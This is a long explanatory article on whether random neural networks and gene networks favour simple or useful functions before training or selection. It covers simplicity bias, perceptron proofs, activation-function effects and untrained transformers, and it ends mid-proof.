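# Are random networks biased toward optimal or efficient features before selection?

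## What would it mean for a random network to be biased before selection?

Many systems in biology and computing are networks, meaning sets of simple elements that affect one another through connections. In a cell, genes switch other genes on and off. In an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind image recognition and chatbots, many small computing units pass numbers to one another. Most research on networks studies them after evolution or training has shaped them. A smaller body of work studies networks whose connections are drawn at random, and it has found that some behaviours and structures, including some useful ones, turn up far more often than others.

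Selection here means any process that keeps or changes networks according to how well they perform, including natural selection, training on data, and an engineer keeping the designs that work. If most random networks already have a useful ability, selection contributed less to that ability in trained or evolved networks than people usually assume.

### Weights, functions and random draws

A unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, and adds up the results, sometimes together with a constant called the threshold term. It then applies an activation function to the sum. The simplest activation function is a step, which outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. ReLU, a popular modern one, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units usually form layers, with each layer taking its inputs from the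 one before. Training adjusts the weights, typically by gradient descent, which takes many small steps to reduce the network's errors on example data. In an untrained network, the weights are still at their initial random values.

A random ensemble is the set of networks produced by drawing connections or weights from a stated probability distribution. Other properties can also be drawn at random. In one of the earliest biological cases, Stuart Kauffman gave each gene in a model a randomly chosen rule for responding to its inputs (Nemenman and Mehta, 2025, *Randomness with constraints*). Nemenman and Mehta recommend fixing what biologists already know, such as the split between excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and drawing the rest at random.

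Whatever weights are drawn, the network computes a function, a rule that gives an output for every input. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define the parameter-function map as the rule that assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network computes. Many settings can produce the same function. For example, doubling every weight in a step unit without a threshold term leaves its outputs unchanged. Some functions take up much more of the space of possible weights than others. P(f) is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. Researchers also call it the prior over functions, because it describes the network before any data is used. For small networks, one can estimate P(f) by drawing weights repeatedly and counting how often each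 function appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for a network with seven yes/no inputs, in one case with ten billion draws.

### The smallest example

Suppose a unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It has a step activation and no threshold term, so it outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0 and 0 otherwise. The two weights are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which is symmetric around zero, such as a bell curve. With four possible inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11), there are 2⁴ = 16 conceivable functions.

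On 00 the sum is zero whatever the weights are, so the output is 0, which rules out half of the sixteen functions. On 10 the output depends only on the sign of w₁, on 01 only on the sign of w₂, and on 11 on the sign of w₁ + w₂. Both weights are positive a quarter of the time, and then the unit computes OR (1 if at least one input is 1). Both are negative another quarter of the time, and then the output is always 0. When the signs differ, the weight that is larger in absolute value determines the output on 11. Either weight is equally likely to be the larger, so each of the two remaining quarters splits into eighths.

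| Weights | Output on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0 0 0 0 | constant 0 | 1/4 |
| Both positive | 0 1 1 1 | OR | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | 0 0 1 1 | copy x₁ | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | 0 0 1 0 | x₁ and not x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₂ larger in size | 0 1 0 1 | copy x₂ | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₁ larger in size | 0 1 0 0 | x₂ and not x₁ | 1/8 |

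Only six functions appear. AND (1 only on 11) is missing because it would need two weights that are each zero or negative but have a positive sum. XOR (1 when exactly one input is 1) is missing because it would need two positive weights whose sum is not positive. Adding a threshold term would let a single unit compute AND, but XOR would still require another layer.

The draw treats positive and negative weights alike and treats the inputs alike, but some functions are still more likely than others. The number of inputs mapped to 1, however, is evenly distributed, with zero, one, two and three each having probability 1/4. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved the general version in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. With n inputs, every count from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has probability 2⁻ⁿ, because for any given sizes of the weights, each of the 2ⁿ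 patterns of plus and minus signs produces a different count. A unit can compute only one function with no ones, but a great many with about half ones. Since the counts are equally likely, the constant function is far more likely than a typical function with about half ones.

So a draw can be uniform over one thing and quite uneven over another, and "random" means little until we say what was sampled. Even the coding of the inputs matters. If we code "off" as −1 instead of 0 and change nothing else, opposite inputs always get opposite outputs, as Mingard and colleagues point out. This rules out OR, and the same random weights now produce only four functions, each with probability 1/4: copy x₁, copy x₂, and the negation of each.

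Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compare this to a choice of coordinates. Random points in a disc crowd toward the middle if their angle and distance from the centre are drawn uniformly, but not if their horizontal and vertical positions are. To show the same effect in a network, they built one whose parameters directly set the waves that make up its output. With random parameters, its functions are spread evenly over frequencies and look like white noise.

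### Simple and complex functions

To say what a draw is lopsided *toward*, researchers need a scale to put functions on. The usual one is descriptional complexity, K, the length of the shortest description of an object. Compare two strings of 32 bits:

01010101010101010101010101010101

01101000111001011101000100111011

"01 sixteen times" describes the first string completely. The second has no obvious description much shorter than the string itself. Listing a function's outputs in a fixed order gives a string like these, as in the table above, where OR is 0111. With seven inputs the string has 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. The string for the function that copies the last input repeats 01 from start to end, so that function counts as very simple.

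The formal version, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string. No program can calculate that length for every string, so researchers estimate it by how well the string compresses, often with Lempel–Ziv methods, which count the distinct patterns in it. The estimate can be badly wrong. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give the example of the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which compress no better than random digits.

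Complex strings are also by far the most numerous, since the number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. A function picked uniformly at random would therefore almost always be irregular. Simplicity bias is the tendency of random draws to produce low-complexity outputs far more often than uniform sampling would. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this tendency is exponential in neural networks.

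Bias does not always favor simple outputs, though. Dingle and colleagues took 32-bit inputs, multiplied each by a matrix of randomly chosen +1s and −1s, and applied a step function to each resulting number. More than half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs. This is a very strong bias, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones.

### Common compared with what?

A property is unusually common only relative to some other distribution, called the baseline or null model, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. In the two-input example, "copy x₁" has probability 1/8. That is twice the 1/16 it would have if all sixteen functions were equally likely, but less than the 1/6 it would have if the six reachable functions were equally likely.

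A common baseline in machine learning is a learner with no preferences. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses one that picks uniformly among all functions that fit the training examples. If the training examples cover 64 of the 128 possible inputs to a Boolean function of seven variables, 2⁶⁴ functions still fit, and the learner does no better than guessing on the other 64 inputs.

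Biologists often use the random ensemble as the baseline. *Bayesian analysis of biological networks* uses it to represent a "functionless" network. Random networks generally have short paths between their nodes, so short paths in a real network need no biological explanation, while departures from the ensemble may be signs of function. The choice of ensemble matters here too. In *Selective pressure on metabolic network structures*, Bernhardsson and Minnhagen (2010) discuss a random model that reproduces the distribution of connections among nodes in metabolic networks, which might suggest that selection had little influence on that feature. They object to the common practice of randomizing a network while keeping each node's number of connections fixed, because selection on other properties can change those numbers as well.

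### Useful, efficient, optimal

An ensemble is biased if its probabilities are uneven relative to some baseline. The property it favours need not be good, and "good" can mean at least three things.

A property is useful if it helps with some task. Suppose the two-input unit has to sound an alarm when either of two sensors fires. OR is the right function, and a quarter of all draws produce it. If the alarm should sound only when both fire, the right function is AND, which no draw produces. Mingard and colleagues (2025) cite the "no free lunch" theorems here, under which all learners do equally badly on average over every possible target. In the two-input example, the random unit always outputs 0 on 00 and outputs 1 half the time on each other input. It gets an average of 2.5 of the four inputs right against a target that gives 0 on 00, and 1.5 against a target that gives 1 there. Half of the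 sixteen targets are of each kind, so the overall average is 2, the same as for coin flips.

A feature is efficient if it performs well for the resources it uses. A unit that copies x₁ with two working connections does the job, but less efficiently than a unit that does it with one.

A property is optimal if no alternative does better. This is by far the strongest of the three claims, because it requires a list of alternatives and a measure of "better". For the alarm that needs both sensors, copying x₁ is right on three of the four inputs. That is optimal within the ensemble, where no function does better, but not among all sixteen functions, because AND is right on all four.

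The fruit fly embryo is a realistic case. About two hours after fertilisation, four "gap genes" become active in bands along its length, and their levels indicate where each nucleus lies between head and tail. In *Deriving a genetic regulatory network from an optimization principle*, Sokolowski, Gregor and colleagues (2023) modelled this network with more than 50 adjustable parameters. They measured its usefulness as the information, in bits, that the gene levels give about position, which is about 4.3 bits in the real embryo. The embryo makes on average about 20% of the physical maximum of gene product. When a computer search tuned the parameters for the most information with the same amount of gene product, it reached about 4.2 bits, with a pattern close to the real one. Allowing more gene product brought no noticeable gain, and in more than a thousand runs no network passed 5 bits. Rather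 different networks did about equally well, so more than one design may be optimal.

Sokolowski and colleagues also drew about 1.6 million parameter settings at random from broad but realistic ranges. The vast majority formed no pattern. They estimated the chance of drawing a network with 4 bits or more at far below one in a million. Excellent networks are therefore present in the space of possibilities but not typical of the ensemble, where a property is typical if most draws have it. The distinction matters because a typical property may have arisen without selection, while some process must still have found one that is merely present.

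A property can be heavily favoured without being typical. Mingard and colleagues studied a seven-input network with unusually large random weights and estimated that its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The average probability is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so a function with that advantage appears only about once in thirty trillion draws. Each complex function is much rarer, but there are so many of them that a typical draw from this network is complex.

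### Two views of selection

On one view, selection produces useful properties from a random starting network. On the other, chance and structure already favour those properties before selection acts, and selection often adds little.

In machine learning the dispute is about generalisation, which means correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe the prevailing explanation as a bias in gradient descent toward solutions that generalise. The rival "volume hypothesis" holds that, among all the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more volume. The cleanest way to distinguish the two is guess-and-check, which draws weights at random until a network fits the data. This is still a form of selection, since it discards the networks that don't fit, but it has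 no preference among those that do, so anything else they have in common comes from the ensemble of random networks. Pakman and colleagues found that the advantage of gradient descent over such sampling generally shrank as the training data grew. It is also possible that the initial bias is real but training erases it. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, found that whether this happens depends on the training recipe.

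The biological version is older, and Kauffman called the second view "order for free". *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (2024) takes an intermediate position, that a randomly connected network can already hold information about its surroundings, which gives natural selection a working circuit to refine. It also criticises the tendency to expect selection to refine every small feature of a circuit, because selection on such small features may be weak compared with chance.

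Some properties may also have become common because they accompany others that selection favoured. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (2025) raises this problem for real gene networks, where several features occur together. Many genes in these networks follow "canalizing" rules, in which one input can settle the output alone, and many follow rules that output mostly 1 or mostly 0. The OR rule has both features, since a single 1 settles its output, and its output is 1 for 1,023 of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten inputs. If selection favoured canalizing rules like this one, outputs that are mostly 1 or mostly 0 would have come with them, even if they were of no use.

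## Do random neural networks favour simple functions?

If a network is small enough, one can test whether it favours simple functions by sampling it at random and counting how often different functions appear. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a seven-input network up to ten billion times. The network had two layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes/no output, and it can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions.

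If all functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice. In fact some functions came up over and over. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which the second item is half as common as the first and the tenth is a tenth as common. The fitted curve was

P(r) = 1 / (r ln N),

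where r is a function's rank and N = 2¹²⁸ is the number of functions. Nothing in this formula is adjustable, because the probabilities have to add up to one. Since ln N is about 88.7, the top function should take about 1.1% of all draws. The rarest should have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, which gives a range of some 39 orders of magnitude.

Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can reveal at most ten orders of magnitude. Mingard and colleagues (2019) checked the same extrapolation on a perceptron, a single unit with a step activation. The number of functions a seven-input perceptron with a threshold term can compute is already known. The line fitted to 100 million draws implied 7.63 billion functions, 91% of the true number. With five inputs, where it was possible to find every function, the rarest ones departed from the line. So the method works fairly well over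 a few orders of magnitude, but the range for the larger network is much wider, at 39 orders.

The second measurement compared each function's frequency with its Lempel–Ziv complexity. This version counts the distinct patterns in the string read forwards and read backwards, averages the two counts, and multiplies the result by log₂ 128 = 7. The alternating string 010101… breaks into three patterns (a 0, a 1, and a copy of what came before), so its complexity is 21. The two constant strings get a value of 7 by definition. In a sample of 100 million draws, every high-probability function had low complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues left out functions that appeared only once, because their estimated probability would be one in 100 million even if they were far rarer.

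### Why common functions should be simple

The pattern fits a formula that Dingle and colleagues (2018) had derived for a much wider class of systems:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. The formula gives an upper limit on each function's probability. If a = 1, the limit halves with every extra bit of complexity, so 20 extra bits lower it by a factor of about a million.

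The formula comes from the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory, the field that studies how much information individual objects contain. If a general-purpose computer runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips, a particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᵏ. So if the shortest program for a string has K bits, the computer prints that string with probability at least 2⁻ᴷ. In 1974, Leonid Levin proved the harder part of the theorem, that all the longer programs for the same string raise this probability by no more than a constant factor.

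A neural network is not a general-purpose computer, but part of the argument still applies. Suppose we run a map from inputs to outputs on every possible input and count how often each output occurs. If a fraction P of the inputs produce a given output, a standard coding method gives that output a label of about log₂(1/P) bits, so common outputs get short labels. For example, an output produced by 1 in 1,024 inputs gets a label of about 10 bits. Anyone who has the map can recover the output from its label, so the output's complexity cannot be much greater than the label's length. Common outputs must therefore be simple.

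This only works if the map itself takes few bits to describe, since otherwise the complexity could be hiding in the map. Dingle and colleagues add four more conditions:

- There must be many more inputs than outputs.
- There must be many outputs.
- The map must be nonlinear.
- The map must not mainly produce strings like the digits of π, whose complexity compression overestimates.

For neural networks, the map is the parameter-function map, the fixed procedure of putting the weights into the network and running it on every input pattern. The number of bits needed to describe this procedure grows only logarithmically with n, the number of network inputs, while a typical function takes 2ⁿ bits to describe. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider the last condition the least understood. Their main evidence that it holds is that no function in their sample was both common and complex.

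The random matrices of +1s and −1s from the previous section show what happens when the map is complex. Each matrix was a map with 1,024 random entries, which contain far more information than a 32-bit output. Dingle and colleagues also built matrices from a single row, shifting it by one place to make each new row. Across 25,000 of these, simplicity bias appeared only when the starting row was simple.

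*Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists protein structures, RNA and models of financial markets among the systems where the same ceiling holds. But the ceiling does not prove that a bias exists, because a map that gave every output the same probability would also stay below it. The argument only shows that if a simple map is strongly biased, its common outputs are simple. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that nobody has yet worked out exactly which systems have the bias.

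### Simple functions that almost never appear

On the coin-flipping computer, every simple string is common, because by definition it has a short program. With a neural network, a simple string is not necessarily common. In the two-input example, OR has the string 0111 and AND has 0001. Neither is more complicated than the other, but OR has probability 1/4 and AND has probability 0.

Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found simple outputs with low probability in essentially every map they studied. Their four maps were a very basic computing machine, economic time series, RNA shapes and polynomial curves. To measure how much these exceptions weaken prediction, they took pairs of outputs and guessed that the simpler one was more probable. The guess was right 78% to 82% of the time when random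 inputs generated the pairs, and 63% to 80% of the time when every output was equally likely to be chosen. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) explain the difference between the two ways of choosing pairs in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*. One can identify any input by naming its output and then giving the input's position in the list of inputs that produce it. If the output is simple and the list is short, this description is short, so the input must be simple. There can be many simple outputs with low probability, but because few inputs are simple, the inputs that produce them make up only a small part of the input space.

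Outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1), up to an unknown constant factor. For outputs at least a thousand times rarer than the ceiling allows (Δ = 10), this limit is about 0.2% of draws, ignoring that factor. The combined probability fell off roughly in this way for a perceptron and for the network with two layers of 40 units. Random draws will therefore seldom produce an exception, although a particular simple function that someone needs may still be one.

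### A proof for a single unit

The coding argument assumes the bias, so a proven case is valuable. In the theorem from the previous section, Mingard and colleagues (2019) proved that for a perceptron without a threshold term, the number of inputs mapped to 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

The proof starts by fixing the sizes of the weights and choosing their signs. Let J be the sum of the positive weights. For any input, we flip the bits where the weight is positive, then add up the sizes of the weights at all positions that are then 1. This total equals J minus the unit's original sum, so the original sum is above zero exactly when the total is below J.

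Flipping only reorders the inputs, so the number of inputs with output 1 equals the number of possible totals below J. J is itself one of the 2ⁿ possible totals, and each pattern of signs gives a different J. The smallest J has no totals below it, the next has one, and so on up to 2ⁿ − 1. All sign patterns are equally likely, so every count from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 is equally likely.

With two inputs and weights of size 3 and 1, the possible totals are 0, 1, 3 and 4:

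| Signs of w₁ and w₂ | J | Totals below J | Function | Inputs mapped to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − − | 0 | none | constant 0 | 0 |
| − + | 1 | 0 | x₂ and not x₁ | 1 |
| + − | 3 | 0, 1 | copy x₁ | 2 |
| + + | 4 | 0, 1, 3 | OR | 3 |

These are the functions that the previous section found for the case where w₁ is the larger weight.

With five inputs, the constant function has a probability of 1/32. The functions that map exactly half of the inputs to 1 together have the same probability, and there are at least 370 of them, so each has an average probability of at most about 1 in 11,800. The theorem therefore establishes a bias toward lopsided functions, those that give nearly all inputs the same output. Such functions always have a short description, because one can list the exceptions. With seven inputs, a function with a single 1 needs a logical formula with at most six connectives ("and"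 or "or"), while listing the ones can take up to 447 connectives for a function with 64 of them.

Random networks are also biased toward simplicity among functions that are equally lopsided, and the strength of this bias depends on the distribution of the weights. For example, the function that copies one input is perfectly balanced and very simple. If the weights come from a uniform distribution, its probability with n inputs is exactly 1/(2ⁿ × n!). That is 1/8 for two inputs, as in the earlier table, and 1/3,840 for five, which is about three times the average for balanced functions. With bell-curve weights, its probability for five inputs is about ten times the average.

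Adding layers makes networks more lopsided. Mingard and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks with infinitely wide layers and no threshold terms, and for some cases with threshold terms. It happens because each ReLU layer makes the signals from different inputs more alike. For example, a single unit gives two inputs with no active bit in common, such as 1000000 and 0100000, the same output half of the time. By the formula in the proof, the chance of the same output rises to about 60%, 66% and 71% with one, two and three hidden layers (layers between the inputs and the output unit). In extremely deep networks of this kind, nearly every random draw gives every input the same output.

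Depth also makes more complicated functions possible, which works against the bias toward simple ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues saw more high-complexity functions as they increased the number of hidden layers from zero to two. With five and eight layers, the distribution moved back toward simple functions.

### Why an exponential preference matters

Since complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, what matters is whether the preference for each simple function is strong enough to offset the numbers.

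An idealised example shows how close this contest is. Suppose that complexity runs from 1 to 128 bits and that the number of functions doubles with every bit. Suppose also that a random network's probability of computing any given function halves with every bit. The two effects then cancel exactly:

| Complexity K | Number of functions | Share of draws if all functions are equally likely | Probability of each function with simplicity bias | Share of draws with simplicity bias |
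|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1/128 |
| 64 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻²² | 1/128 |
| 118 | 1.7 × 10³⁵ | 0.05% | 4.7 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1/128 |
| 128 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 50% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 1/128 |

Mingard and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in a real network with ten layers and moderately sized weights, where the distribution over complexity was nearly flat across 100 million draws.

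A flat distribution does not mean that most random networks are simple. In the idealised example, half of all draws still have a complexity above 64 bits. But simplicity bias raises the chance of drawing a function with 64 bits or fewer to 1/2, from about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ if all functions were equally likely.

The cancellation also depends on how fast probability falls with complexity. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (Hamzi and Dingle, 2024) distinguishes three increasingly strong meanings of "simplicity bias": a loose tendency for complex outputs to be rarer, a ceiling on probability that falls exponentially with complexity, and a ceiling that falls as 2^(−*a*K) with *a* close to 1. Only the third gives a flat distribution. If the probability in the example fell as 2^(−0.9K) instead of 2^(−K), the share of draws with 64 bits or fewer would drop from one half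 to about 1%. This is why the network with unusually large weights in the previous section mostly produced complex functions. Its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average, but full cancellation in the example requires a factor of about 3 × 10³⁶.

A bias toward simple functions can shorten a guess-and-check search, which draws random networks until one fits all the training examples. Pakman and colleagues note that if a random network fits with probability p, the search takes 1/p draws on average. For 64 yes/no examples and a learner with no preference among functions, that is 2⁶⁴ draws, or about 18 billion billion. With the probabilities in the table, a target function of 10 bits comes up once in 65,536 draws on average, so the search takes at most that many on average.

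### Other measures and other weights

Lempel–Ziv complexity is one choice among many, and the result could in principle be a quirk of compression. Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other measures:

- how evenly the outputs divide between 0 and 1
- the length of a minimised logical formula for the function
- how often flipping one or two input bits changes the output
- the share of inputs for which flipping some single bit changes the output

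Probability fell with complexity on every measure, though the measures differ on individual functions. For example, 010101… has maximal complexity on the first measure because it contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

Some functions drawn from random networks reach the maximum Lempel–Ziv complexity, yet a network of the same design learns them better than it learns truly random functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks favour a kind of regularity that this compression-based measure does not fully capture.

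*Solomonoff induction* (2026) raises a philosophical objection. Even if Kolmogorov complexity is an objective standard of simplicity, no program can compute it, so any actual predictor must correspond to some computable measure of description length, and there are many of those. The agreement among five measures makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of compression, but it cannot show that the favoured functions are simple in an absolute sense. The claim about networks requires only that the functions people want networks to learn are simple by similar measures.

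The distribution of the weights often has little effect on the bias toward simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew weights from normal and uniform distributions of several widths, and the curve of probability against rank hardly changed. The perceptron theorem also holds for any weight distribution that is symmetric around zero. However, widening the distribution barely affects the bias in ReLU networks but greatly weakens it in networks with some other activation functions.

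### From truth tables to images

Researchers fix a set of images and treat the list of labels a network assigns to those images as its function, because nobody can write out its answer to every possible photograph. Ten images and two labels allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists, few enough to count. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with ten handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. Across ten million randomly drawn networks, some lists appeared far more often than others.

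The counts also closely matched a theoretical formula. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the outputs for any fixed set of inputs follow a joint bell-curve distribution, called a Gaussian process, which one can calculate from the network's design. The formula can estimate probabilities much too small to measure by counting. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to 1,000 small colour photographs from another collection, CIFAR10, and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Among 250 random draws, the more probable lists of labels were simpler. A list counted as simpler if fewer of the photographs could be altered slightly to make the network label them differently.

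Whether the bias is useful depends on how probable the correct labels are. Valle Pérez and colleagues took 10,000 images from collections with ten categories each, and split each collection's categories into two groups of five. They then estimated the probability that a random network would sort every image into the right group. This probability fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the correct labels with random ones.

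A theorem from learning theory turns this probability into a guarantee for guess-and-check:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

Here ε is the expected error on new images, m is the number of training images, P is the probability that a random network labels them all correctly, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the guarantee was an error of at most 13.4%, and networks trained by gradient descent had an error of 2.3%. For CIFAR10 the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%, so the guarantee was barely better than the 50% error of coin flips.

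Working backwards from these guarantees gives a rough value for P. For MNIST it is around 10⁻⁶²⁰, whereas coin flips would label all 10,000 images correctly with probability 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. Random networks are therefore over two thousand orders of magnitude more likely than coin flips to produce the correct labels, but networks that do so are still far too rare to find by random drawing.

For CIFAR10 the probability is around 10⁻²⁸⁸⁰. The exponent differs from that of coin flips by less than 5%, and two ways of approximating such probabilities differed by up to about 10% in a smaller test. For a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, the guarantee was 51.8%, which makes the correct labels slightly less likely than they would be under coin flips. A bias toward lopsided labellings may be part of the reason. Mingard and colleagues (2019) found that random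 convolutional networks tend to give most images in a sample the same label, while the correct labels here divide the photographs about evenly.

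## Which design choices create the bias, and when is it unhelpful?

Most of the networks in the previous section had ReLU units. Teney and colleagues (2024) tried other designs, changing one component at a time in networks with random weights. They found that simplicity bias comes from a few popular components, not from neural networks in general. A network made of other components can be biased toward complicated functions.

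### Measuring a random network on a grid

For these comparisons, Teney and colleagues used networks with two inputs and one output, all ordinary numbers rather than yes/no values. They drew the weights at random and evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid of evenly spaced points, with both inputs running from −1 to 1. If each output sets the brightness of one pixel, the function becomes a greyscale image. A simple function looks like a smooth gradient, and a very complex one looks like television static.

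The weights came from a uniform distribution over a range often used at the start of training, about −0.22 to 0.22 for a layer of 64 units with 64 inputs. An extra factor scaled all the weights up or down. Bell-curve and long-tailed distributions gave similar results.

Teney and colleagues measured the complexity of each picture in three ways:

- Frequency. Any such picture is a sum of waves. The measure is their average frequency, with stronger waves counting for more.
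- Polynomial order. The picture is also roughly a sum of polynomials, from flat and straight-line terms up to terms of order 100. The measure is the average order, weighted in the same way.
- Compressibility. This is a form of the Lempel–Ziv complexity from the previous section, applied to the outputs after rounding them to ten levels.

As a formula, the frequency measure is

C = Σ |c(k)| · |k| / Σ |c(k)|,

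where c(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency k. An average like this can mislead. Equal parts of a wave with frequency 1 and a wave with frequency 9 score 5, and so does a single wave with frequency 5. In the random networks, however, the frequencies always clustered around one peak, and the three measures agreed closely.

### The activation function

With ReLU, virtually every random network had low complexity, whatever its depth and the size of its weights. This is a stronger result than for yes/no inputs, where a random draw could quite easily give a complex function. The spacing of the inputs probably explains part of the difference. Neighbouring points on the grid are only about 0.03 apart, and a ReLU network's output usually changes little over that distance, while two different yes/no inputs are always at least a full step apart.

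ReLU networks are insensitive to the size of the weights because multiplying a ReLU's input by ten also multiplies its output by ten. If we multiply all the weights and threshold terms in a layer by ten, the layer's outputs become ten times larger but keep the same pattern.

Most other activation functions don't have this property. A sine unit with weights ten times as large oscillates ten times as fast. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that is almost straight near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. Large weights push most inputs onto the flat ends, so the output jumps suddenly between them instead of changing gradually. When Teney and colleagues increased the weights or added layers, complexity rose dramatically in networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations. Smooth variants of ReLU, such as the GELU function common in language models, behaved much like ReLU, with a slight rise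 in complexity.

### The other components

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random functions | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 | Complexity no longer depends on the size of the weights | The rescaling cancels any overall growth in the signals |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Very low complexity at any depth | Part of the signal bypasses the activation functions |
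| Multiplicative gating, which multiplies one signal by another | Higher complexity, even with ReLU | Products of waves contain higher frequencies |
| More layers | Higher complexity with tanh, sine or bell-shaped units, hardly any change with ReLU | Each layer bends a signal that earlier layers have already bent |
| More units per layer | No change | The contributions of the units average out |

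Gating multiplies signals, which can create frequencies higher than those of the inputs. For example, multiplying a wave with 3 cycles across the picture by one with 5 gives a mixture of waves with 2 and 8 cycles. Gating in several layers can repeat this step.

Widening the network did not make the functions that random weights usually produce more complex, even though a wider network can represent more functions. The size of the threshold terms made no difference either.

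These measures leave a lot out. For example, two activation functions can produce equally complex pictures with visibly different patterns, and Teney and colleagues have no measure for that difference. They also worked mostly with small networks, and their results come from simulations, not proofs.

### A network with no frequency bias

The network from the first section whose random functions look like white noise has one layer of sine units. Each unit has a fixed frequency, and only the strength and horizontal shift of its wave can change.

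Teney and colleagues trained this network to reproduce a 64 × 64 pixel photograph. The network took a pixel's coordinates as input and predicted its brightness, and it was trained on a random 40% of the pixels. It learned those pixels perfectly, but its output on the remaining 60% looked essentially random. Countless sums of waves pass through the training points, and most of them fluctuate sharply between those points. ReLU networks filled the gaps smoothly but blurred fine detail.

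Chiang and colleagues found that networks with random weights usually generalise well if they happen to fit the training data. Teney and colleagues could reproduce this with a different measure of error, but not with the unbiased network. Good generalisation therefore depends both on fitting the data and on whether the functions that random networks tend to compute suit the task.

They also trained networks on the photograph and then shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions. Networks with tanh or sine units kept some of their complexity, because training had made some of their weights larger. So a ReLU network can compute a complex function, but only with precisely arranged weights, which almost never occur in random draws.

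### Untrained transformers

Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, combine several of these components. They read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their attention layers give each position in a text a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. Ordinary layers, usually with GELU or a similar activation function, sit between the attention layers.

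Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. For each sequence, they drew new weights, supplied one random token, and always took the most probable next token. The sequences were fairly compressible. Changing GELU to ReLU made them simpler, while tanh, sine and larger signals inside the network made them more complex. Attention involves multiplication and should push toward complexity, but layer normalisation, residual connections and GELU push toward simplicity.

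How repetitive a sequence is says little about which functions a transformer can learn. For that question, researchers often use sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes/no function on a given input is the number of single bits that would change the output if flipped. Consider three functions of a string of N bits:

- PARITY is 1 if the number of ones is even. Every flip changes the answer, so the sensitivity is N on every input.
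- FIRST copies the first bit. Only that bit matters, so the sensitivity is 1 on every input.
- MAJORITY is 1 if more than half the bits are ones. A flip matters only when the vote is nearly tied, so most inputs have a sensitivity of zero.

All three have very short descriptions. FIRST is the "copy x₁" function from the two-input example, where it had a probability of 1/8. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that FIRST and PARITY take up zero volume in the space of transformer weights when inputs are long.

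### Why sensitive functions take up no volume

The proof starts from a limit on the influence of one bit. Let x be an input and x′ the same input with one bit flipped. Then

change in output ≤ C · B(x) · B(x′) / N,

where C depends on the design and the range of the weights, but not on the input. The factor 1/N appears because attention averages over all positions, so a single bit has only a small share in the result.

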